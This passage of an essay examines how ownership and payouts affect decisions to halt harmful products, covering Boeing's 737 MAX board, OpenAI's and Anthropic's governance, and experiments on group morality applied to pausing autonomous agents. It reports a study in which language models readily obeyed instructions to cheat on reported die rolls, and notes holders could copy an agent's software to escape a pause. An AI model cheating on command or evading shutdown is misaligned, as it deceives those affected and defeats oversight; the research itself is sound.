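Boeing's directors could not claim that the danger was secret, at least after 29 October 2018, when a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because it was relying on a single faulty sensor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

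Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf for failing to monitor safety. Before filing their full complaint they obtained 44,000 internal documents, according to Shapira and Zingales. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on the complaint's account of these documents in September 2021, when she allowed the main claims to go ahead. Her ruling gives an unusually detailed picture of what a board did with a decision to pause in front of it:

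- In the first weeks after the Lion Air crash, directors heard about it mainly through messages from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who defended the plane and complained about press coverage.
- On 23 November the board held its first call about the crash. Attendance was optional.
- In mid-December it discussed the crash at a regular meeting.
- In February 2019 it considered an internal investigation and decided to put one off while regulators did theirs.
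- It first discussed grounding the plane after the second crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded it on 13 March.

David Calhoun, the lead director, later told reporters that the board had considered grounding the plane after the first crash. Zurn concluded that the documents, as the shareholders presented them, contradicted his account.

### What directors have to monitor

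The duty to monitor comes from a 1996 Delaware case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors can breach it by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or by having such a system and consciously ignoring its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job, so misjudging a risk is not enough.

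Since 2019, Delaware courts have demanded more of boards in overseeing risks central to a company's business. Safety is plainly one of these for a maker of passenger planes, but Boeing's board had no committee responsible for it and no regular schedule for discussing it. The audit committee handled mostly financial risk. Similarly, THORChain's alarm detected money missing from the network's own vaults but not harm to anyone else.

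Zurn found that the shareholders had a plausible case that Boeing's board had no proper system for hearing about safety and that it had treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning.

JD Supra reports that Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. Victims' families had to bring their own claims. The duty to monitor therefore protects the company from losses. It gives directors less reason to worry about harm that outsiders bear and the company will never have to pay for, although Delaware law forbids them to knowingly break the law for profit.

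Shareholders may also find it harder to bring such cases in future. Shapira and Zingales point out that Delaware's legislature restricted shareholders' access to company records in 2025.

### Was Boeing's board protecting its payouts?

Seven weeks after the first crash, Boeing (2018) announced that its board had raised the quarterly dividend by 20%, to $2.055 a share. Someone with 1,000 shares would receive about $340 more each quarter. The board also authorised $20 billion of share buybacks, replacing an $18 billion programme from the year before. Muilenburg praised the company's "strong operational performance".

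The timing doesn't show that directors kept the plane flying to pay for the dividend, though it looks bad. Boeing had also announced a large buyback the previous December, before any crash. According to JD Supra, the court referred to the shareholders' allegation of a "misplaced focus on rapid production", but the case settled, so no trial tested it. A board focused on production can also neglect safety without ever weighing a grounding against its cost.

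With hindsight, grounding the plane would have been in the owners' interest. Boeing stopped buying back shares within days of the second crash, and by January 2020 it put its costs from the crisis at $18.6 billion. But in December 2018, a selfish owner would not have known whether there would be a second crash. Suppose that grounding the fleet for five months while Boeing repaired the software would have cost $5 billion, and that a second crash would cost $18.6 billion. Grounding would have paid for itself on average if the chance of a crash in those months was above about 27%.

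The FAA had estimated that month that without a repair the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or very roughly one every three years. The estimate became public a year later. At that rate, the chance of a fatal crash over five months was perhaps 14%. An owner who knew the estimate and cared only about money might therefore have kept the plane flying, but one who gave even moderate weight to the passengers would have grounded it.

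Boeing's directors don't appear to have made any calculation like this. They knew about the first crash and had the power to ask for a grounding, but they hadn't tried hard to find out whether there would be another crash. Ignorance explains their inaction better than a deliberate choice of income over safety, though the ruling leaves open the possibility that they preferred not to ask.

### OpenAI's directors remove the chief executive

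OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and most board members had to be independent directors with no shares. The company warned investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

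On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision. Three of them, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and, like other employees, had a financial stake. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair, resigned from the company the same day.

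Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The people who brought this about had rights to income but no vote.

Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, the largest, had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers OpenAI depended on, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and it told OpenAI's other employees that it would have jobs for them too.

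More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees then signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned.

Signing the letter was an easy financial decision for someone with a million dollars in shares. It took almost no effort, and Microsoft's offer meant that signatories would probably keep a job whatever happened. The free-riding problem that keeps small shareholders from acting had therefore almost disappeared.

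### Other reasons to sign

Money wasn't the only reason to sign the letter, and there is no good way to measure how much it mattered. The board never explained publicly what Altman had been less than candid about, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a short statement from directors most of them didn't know. Emmett Shear, the board's choice as interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could therefore have signed because the directors had given no reason to support their decision.

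Loyalty and fear also played a part. Toner later said on a podcast that some employees were waiting to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or were afraid of losing the company. She said people also feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Toner had an obvious interest in explaining why the staff had turned against the board, but her account is believable because she credits them with several motives, most of them respectable.

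Sutskever's behaviour suggests that fear of collapse was important. He voted to remove Altman, then signed the letter three days later and wrote that he had never meant to harm OpenAI. He already knew the board's reasons, so poor communication can't explain his change of mind. His financial stake could explain it, but he had the same stake when he voted to remove Altman.

A better test would compare employees who were about to sell shares with new recruits who had none to sell. But more than 90% of the staff signed, so the two groups may not have differed much.

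The crisis is also only indirect evidence of how employees would respond if a board tried to stop harm. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the crisis arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development, and that the old board had acted within its authority. Employees who fought to bring back a chief executive might still have accepted a delay to a dangerous product, especially if the directors had shown them evidence.

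### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits and gave everyone with a stake ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

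The foundation kept the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and gained a much more definite interest in the company's value. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, its shares were worth about $130 billion. If delaying a new model cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion on paper, money it could otherwise have spent on charitable work. Under the old arrangement, it stood to receive only what was left after investors reached their caps, which might have been nothing for many years.

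The restructuring had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who obtained some protection against this conflict. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model.

These powers are more precise than the old board's. Directors can now stop a dangerous product without removing the chief executive. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so largely the same people enforced the limits and ran the business. The agreement required only two foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board, and it allowed a year to arrange that.

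### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which also develops AI models, gave the power to elect some of its directors to an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023, holds a special class of shares that carries this power but no meaningful claim on profits. The number of directors it can elect was to rise in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

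Investors who want a more profitable policy can't get it just by buying shares, because the votes for those seats stay with the trust when the other shares change hands. This protects against the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described.

The trustees can't stop anything themselves, however. They would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with others who would. The separation from income also covers the trustees but not the whole board, which has included Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the company's founders and shareholders.

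Anthropic's design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this override as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but investors could also use it to take back control. A few large investors could organise that more easily than thousands of small ones, so an override of this kind should become harder to use as ownership becomes more dispersed. The free-riding problem that discourages shareholders from monitoring a company would also discourage them from organising against the trustees who monitor it for them.

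Anthropic's trust has no obvious protection against the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and the company rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which are also investors. Both groups could put pressure on directors who halted a profitable model without using the override.

### What independence achieved

Separating control from income would have done little at DuPont while executives kept the evidence about PFOA to themselves. The directors had bonuses tied to earnings, but unpaid directors who had never heard of PFOA wouldn't have ordered an incinerator either. Most of Boeing's directors came from outside the company, but they had no regular way of learning about safety problems. A different pay scheme would have helped them less than a reporting system that covered MCAS and a habit of asking questions.

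Three OpenAI directors who held no shares helped make a decision that threatened an $86 billion company, which would have been much harder if their own savings had been in it. They couldn't make the decision last, because the business consisted largely of employees who could quit and computers that an investor owned. Anthropic's trust makes it harder for investors to vote out independent directors, but investors can still apply pressure in the same informal ways.

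An autonomous agent has few or no employees, so a committee that paused one would have less to fear from a mass resignation. The nearest equivalent to Microsoft's offer would be for the holders to copy the agent's software and run it elsewhere. The committee could make this harder by controlling the agent's wallet and accounts as well as its off switch, but then the holders would have to trust the committee not to take their money.

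## Experiments and statistical studies on stakes, groups and harm

The cases so far all mix several causes. At THORChain, for example, the owners' share of the harm varied together with how certain the harm was and how useful a stop would be. An experiment can change one of these factors and hold the others fixed, though usually with small sums and student volunteers. Studies of companies involve real profits and injuries, but researchers can rarely assign ownership.

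### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. They offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some of them. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money.

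In another version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 26 of the 36 sellers (72%) accepted €10 or less at least once. In a bigger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76%, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

Two later papers dispute these results, which seem to be bad news for agents whose owners trade their tokens. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) argued that the results should be read in the opposite way. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) found a different flaw, which was that the people who decided alone had chosen once, while the traders had ten chances to give in. Its experiment, in Zurich, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repeated chances. People could take up to 20 Swiss francs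 for themselves or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for a leprosy patient's operation. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less.

| | One round | At least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition did. Part of the increase comes from the counting method, since one lapse in ten rounds puts someone in the right-hand column. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above 41%.

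Most people in the ten-round version without a market changed their price at least once. Of these people, 42% would take 10 francs or less in their most generous round, and 89% would in their least generous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good deed as permission for a later selfish one, though they didn't design the experiment to test this.

If a pause expires automatically, as Lido's did, owners have to give up the income again each time they renew it, and some who would do so once won't do it every time. A pause that lasts until a vote lifts it may have the same effect if supporters of restarting keep calling votes.

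### When one yes is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, used the same mice to study groups. They put 128 people into groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, whatever the others did, but a single yes killed all eight mice. 58.6% said yes, compared with 46% of people deciding alone about one mouse. (The comparison group again has 124 people and the same result as in 2013, so it appears to be the same group, and the two mouse findings aren't fully independent.)

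All the mice in the group version died, but that is weak evidence that being in a group changed anyone's decision. One yes was enough to kill the mice, and if each of eight people has a 46% chance of saying yes, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time.

People's beliefs provide better evidence. Falk and colleagues asked each person how likely it was that the other seven had all refused the money, the only case in which that person's choice could save the mice. Those who thought this unlikely were much more willing to take the money. People may have adjusted their beliefs to excuse their choices, but in a later version of the experiment, outsiders with nothing to gain gave similar estimates.

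That version replaced the mice with a children's cancer charity. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups played again after learning that their donation was gone, that figure rose by 12.5 percentage points, while people who had decided alone hardly changed their behavior.

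Falk and colleagues also had members of some groups choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95% of later choosers did too. Only 2 of 30 groups saved their donation. Many token votes also show a running count, so an early block of votes against a pause could persuade later voters that supporting the pause is pointless.

Between a seventh and a fifth of the people in these experiments appeared to refuse the money on principle, even when they thought refusing would achieve nothing. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2022) cites an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir on leprosy operations, in which people in groups were no less likely to donate. Bartling and Özdemir thought that a very strong social norm might remove the excuse that somebody else would do the harm anyway.

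### Votes that hardly count

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, found the reverse tendency. The 104 people in their experiment were in groups of 4 to 24. Some members of each group could vote for an option that paid them more, or for a fairer one that was better for the group as a whole. They could also abstain and save a small voting fee. The computer then picked one of these members at random and carried out that person's choice.

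This method let the experimenters set the exact chance that a vote would decide the outcome, from 9% to 100%. As that chance fell, those who voted became more likely to choose the fair option, though it never won a majority of their votes. Abstention contributed to this shift. Tyran and Wagner (2016) report in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* that as the chance rose, selfish votes increased faster than ethical votes decreased. People who wanted the money therefore tended to abstain when their vote was unlikely to matter.

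People get some satisfaction from voting for what they think is right, whether or not their side wins. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1971 that someone who wouldn't give $100 to charity might vote for a $100 tax on everyone to fund it, because their vote is very unlikely to decide whether the tax passes.

### Why both results can be true

In the mouse experiment, people earned the €10 by their own act, so the money was certain and only the harm depended on the rest of the group. Let p be the chance of being pivotal, m the money and c the amount a person would give up to avoid causing the harm. That person takes the money if

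m > p × c

In the voting experiment, the extra money depended on which option the group ended up with. Let x be a voter's extra income if the selfish option wins (less any value they put on the fairer result), and d the satisfaction of voting for the right thing. Ignoring abstention, they vote ethically if

d > p × x

A small p reduces the harm in the first formula and the income in the second, so the same person can behave worse in a group when paid for their own act but better when voting on everyone's income.

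A vote to pause an agent is of the second kind, because holders lose the income if the pause passes, however they voted. The model in the second section has no d, and adding it can change the result. In that section's example, a 10% holder would lose $45,000 from a pause and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being pivotal, so a vote against the pause was worth $45. If voting for the pause gives this holder $50 worth of satisfaction, they vote for it. But a holder that large may well have a 1 in 10 chance of being pivotal. Voting for the pause then has an expected cost of $4,500, which far exceeds the $50 of satisfaction.

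Selling tokens to somebody who will vote to keep the agent running is of the first kind. Suppose a 1% holder would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm, and a bidder offers $500 above the market price. If those tokens have a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the vote, the holder gains a certain $500 by selling and values the expected harm at only $5. Hart and Zingales called this amoral drift, and the mouse experiment is some evidence that people reason this way. Dispersed owners could therefore be more ethical than large ones when they vote and less ethical when they sell.

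The experiments also differ in how responsible people feel. Tyran and Wagner note that when a computer picks one voter at random, that voter alone decides the outcome and can't blame anyone else. Because holders in an ordinary vote can always blame other voters, the voting experiment may make people look more ethical than they would be in a DAO.

### How reliable is the ethical vote?

The finding about the satisfaction of voting well has weaker support than the other. Tyran and Wagner reviewed nine experiments on whether people vote more ethically when their vote matters less. Two clearly supported the idea, three supported it weakly and four did not support it.

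Moses Shayo and Alon Harel ran one of the weakly supportive experiments, with 360 people. They varied the chance of being pivotal much more widely than Feddersen and colleagues had. When the chance was 24%, 29% of the voters with money at stake voted to share it equally, compared with 40% when the chance was 0.01%. That difference was only marginally significant, and it was modest given that the expected cost of an ethical vote fell 2,400-fold. In another experiment, with 459 people, Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found that the chance of being pivotal had no effect on votes to share money equally.

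Experiments with ordinary majority votes also have conflicting results, so picking one voter at random doesn't explain the disagreement. Some of these experiments suggest that people also like to vote with the majority. In 2004, Tyran found that among 220 students voting on whether to donate money to charity, those who expected more support for a donation were more likely to vote for it. In a DAO where one delegate has two-fifths of the delegated votes, that delegate's announcement could sway small holders in either direction.

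People may also avoid learning what effect their vote would have. Ohndorf and Momsen ran an experiment on voting, climate change and information avoidance, and concluded that a moral bias in elections might be less likely than previously thought.

The evidence gives slight reason to expect small holders to vote more ethically than large ones, and better reason to expect them to leave the work to others.

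### A button that anyone can press

A pause doesn't always require a majority, since any one of THORChain's operators can stop the network for an hour. This changes the effect of group size, because one conscientious person can prevent the harm.

Campos-Mercade ran an experiment with 378 people in Hamburg. One, two or three people each had €10 and could pay €3 to make sure that a stranger received €5. If more than one person paid, the stranger still received only €5. Over the whole experiment, people paid 56% of the time when alone, 43% with one other person and 36% with two others.

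Each person paid less often in a group, but the stranger didn't necessarily get help less often. One person alone paid 56% of the time. If choices are independent, at least one person would pay 68% of the time in a group of two, where each pays 43% of the time, and 74% of the time in a group of three, where each pays 36% of the time.

The result reverses if nearly everybody is willing to help. Campos-Mercade told some groups how many of their potential members had paid when alone. People who had paid were more likely to leave the paying to others when they knew that most of the others had paid too. The stranger then did better with a single potential helper than with a group.

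The theory behind this gives a simple formula. Suppose pressing the button costs a conscientious holder c in trouble and is worth b to them, and there are n holders. If there are enough conscientious holders for them to start relying on one another, the chance that nobody presses it is

(c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

With c at $10 and b at $100, the chance that somebody presses the button is 99% for two holders and about 90% for a hundred. A hundred holders are therefore much more reliable than one person who has a 50% chance of being conscientious, but less reliable than one whose chance is 95%. The formula assumes that everyone has the same information and nobody can see whether another holder has already acted. A public alarm that shows no one has pressed the button yet should help.

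Real emergencies show a similar pattern. Campos-Mercade reanalysed 80 studies of whether bystanders help a person in need. In 48 of them, someone was more likely to help when a group was present, and in the other 32, help was more likely when the bystander was alone. A lone bystander was more likely to help than a group in situations where more than about 80% of people would help when alone.

For an agent with many investors, most of whom probably wouldn't bother to intervene, this is an argument for letting each of them pause it briefly in an emergency. The experiments didn't test the opposite risk, that one holder out of a hundred pauses the agent for no good reason or to profit from a fall in the token's price.

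### What owning a stake does to a vote

Shayo and Harel's experiment also contains the most direct evidence on payouts. Each group had four voters who could gain money from the result and two observers who couldn't. Between 75% and 100% of the observers chose the equal division, depending on the chance of being pivotal, compared with 29% to 40% of the voters in the conditions reported above. Being able to gain money affected people's choices far more than the chance of being pivotal did.

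That gap supports paying a pause committee a flat fee, as Arbitrum does. But it comes from a choice about how to divide $50, and the observers had nothing to lose by being fair, unlike Arbitrum's council members.

Outside the laboratory, a stake can make people more careful. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave financial assets to randomly chosen Israelis before the 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Among the 1,345 participants, those given assets were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than a control group without them to vote for parties that favoured the peace process.

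The sums were too small for anyone to profit by changing their vote. Jha and Shayo concluded that the participants had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict. The result fits a high own-loss share, because war lowers the value of people's assets. It also suggests that a small stake can reduce ignorance by giving owners a reason to follow the news. It doesn't show how people vote when a harm raises the value of what they own.

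Payments can also put people off. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store if the government decided to build one near their homes. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8% said they would, but support fell to 24.6% when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the money had weakened the residents' sense of civic duty, although some people may have taken the offer as a sign of danger.

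The survey was hypothetical, and the residents would have lived beside the waste. An agent's investors chose to buy a source of income, and the agent may harm people they never meet. The investors are less likely than the residents to see a payout as a bribe.

### Pollution by public and private companies

Studies of companies can show whether these effects persist when the stakes are large. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than similar public ones and were less likely to incur environmental penalties. Companies owned by private equity funds did no better than public ones.

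Public companies were no cleaner than private ones, which counts against the idea that small owners are reliably more ethical. But shareholders in public companies seldom vote on emissions, so the comparison is better evidence of how managers act for dispersed owners than of what those owners want. Among public companies, those with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards had lower emissions, which Shive and Forster interpret as a sign that oversight helps. Companies were not randomly assigned to public or private ownership, and a family that keeps its company private may differ from other owners in many ways.

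In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, so they could come closer to an experiment by comparing the subsidiaries it affected with those it didn't. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the affected subsidiaries. Production doesn't seem to have increased, but the companies apparently spent less on pollution controls.

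This is the best available test of the own-loss share, because the ruling reduced the part of the harm that owners would pay for without changing the harm itself. The owners responded as the model predicts, though not by a large amount. They spent less on the same kind of measure as the incinerator that DuPont decided against. Each owner was a parent company with full control, so we can't tell from the study whether thousands of small holders would react the same way.

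### Earnings targets and injured workers

A company's share price often falls when it misses analysts' yearly profit forecasts, so managers may be tempted to put meeting the forecast ahead of safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. Companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending.

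The pattern suggests that managers accept more injuries to reach a target. It could partly reflect another pressure, such as a rush of orders that both raises profits and tires workers. But the link was stronger where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims, as the model predicts when owners bear less of the cost.

Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that injury rates at public companies fell by about 11% to 15% after private equity funds bought them, and stayed lower. A buyout replaces scattered shareholders with one owner that has a large stake and close control, so concentrating the income didn't make these companies more careless. The buyouts may have freed managers from quarterly targets.

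This seems to conflict with Shive and Forster's finding that private equity owners pollute as much as public companies do. One possible explanation is that an injured worker costs the employer money through insurance, lost time and staff turnover, while greenhouse gases mostly harm other people. A concentrated owner has the power and the incentive to reduce the harms the company pays for. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

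Holders of an agent that pays out every week can check its earnings against a target much more often than shareholders who watch a company's annual profits. If expected payouts influence developers the way analysts' forecasts influence company managers, the risk that a developer loosens a safeguard is greatest when earnings are slightly below what holders expect, because loosening it could make up the difference.

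### Telling a machine to make money

The owners in these studies decide for themselves or hire people, whereas an agent's owners give instructions to software. Nils Köbis and colleagues found that this makes dishonesty easier. Their paper, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number.

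About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they could set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12% to 16% asked for full honesty. Participants who chose "profit" could benefit from the cheating without telling the machine to lie.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human assistants. People didn't always ask for more cheating from the models than from the humans, but the models were far more likely to obey an instruction to cheat completely. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models are now old, so the exact rates of obedience may no longer apply, but the behaviour of the people giving the instructions is less likely to have changed.

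Owners of a revenue-sharing agent are usually like the people in these studies who set a goal. They want the agent to earn money and may know little about how it does so. The harm in these studies was a small overpayment by the experimenters, and each person gave instructions alone. If a group of holders voted for a goal such as "increase revenue", each could blame the machine for the method and the other holders for the goal.

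The experiment also measured the instructions people gave the machine at the start. It didn't test whether they would stop the machine after learning that it was cheating. Someone who was careless about the instructions might still step in when shown clear evidence, or might find it even easier to let the machine keep running than to give it a dishonest order.

### The experiment that is missing

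No published experiment is known to have given people shares in an agent's income and the power to stop it. One could be fairly simple. Participants would own shares in a program that earns real money over twenty rounds. At some point it would start to earn more by draining a fund, and everyone would see a report. They would then vote on whether to pause it for the next round. The experimenters would vary three things:

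- *The payout.* Some owners would receive a share of the program's earnings, and others a flat fee of about the same average size.
- *The own-loss share.* The fund would belong either to the owners or to a charity, with the same amount at risk.
- *The number of holders.* A program would have 1, 10 or 100 owners.

The experiment needs a comparison group of owners on a flat fee, because they might also be slow to pause the program if they missed the report or found the vote confusing. Only the extra delay among owners who share the earnings would be evidence that payouts make owners less willing to act. The model predicts a large extra delay when the charity's money is at risk, and little or none when the fund is the owners' own and the possible loss is greater than the income.

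Changing the number of owners also changes each owner's stake when they split a fixed sum. If a program earns $100, each of 100 owners has a stake of only $1, so they could vote differently from a smaller group because their stakes are smaller or because each vote is less likely to decide the result. To separate these effects, the experimenters would need additional groups in which each owner's stake stays the same as the group grows. They should also ask people how likely they think their vote is to decide the result, as Falk and colleagues did.

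The experiment would need about 2,900 people. An 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the mouse experiment (46% against 58.6%) requires about 240 people in each condition, nearly twice as many as Falk and colleagues had, and the two payouts, two kinds of fund and three group sizes make 12 conditions. This total is based only on each person's first vote, cast before seeing anyone else's. After that, members of a group influence one another, so a group of 100 counts as a single observation.

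Three further conditions would test the findings above. In one, any single owner could pause the program. In another, owners would have to click a link to read the report, which would show whether people with a share of the earnings are less likely to click. In a third, owners could sell their shares during the experiment, which would show whether the people who care most about the charity vote for a pause or sell and leave.

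Even a good result would come from volunteers who hadn't chosen to invest, and people who buy an agent's tokens may care more about income or understand the technology better. A real project could run a drill instead. It would announce a harmless test without giving the date, then ask holders to approve a one-hour pause and tell a random half of them how much income they would lose. The difference in response between the two halves would measure how much a reminder of lost income slows real owners down, though owners who know a drill is coming may be unusually quick to approve the pause.
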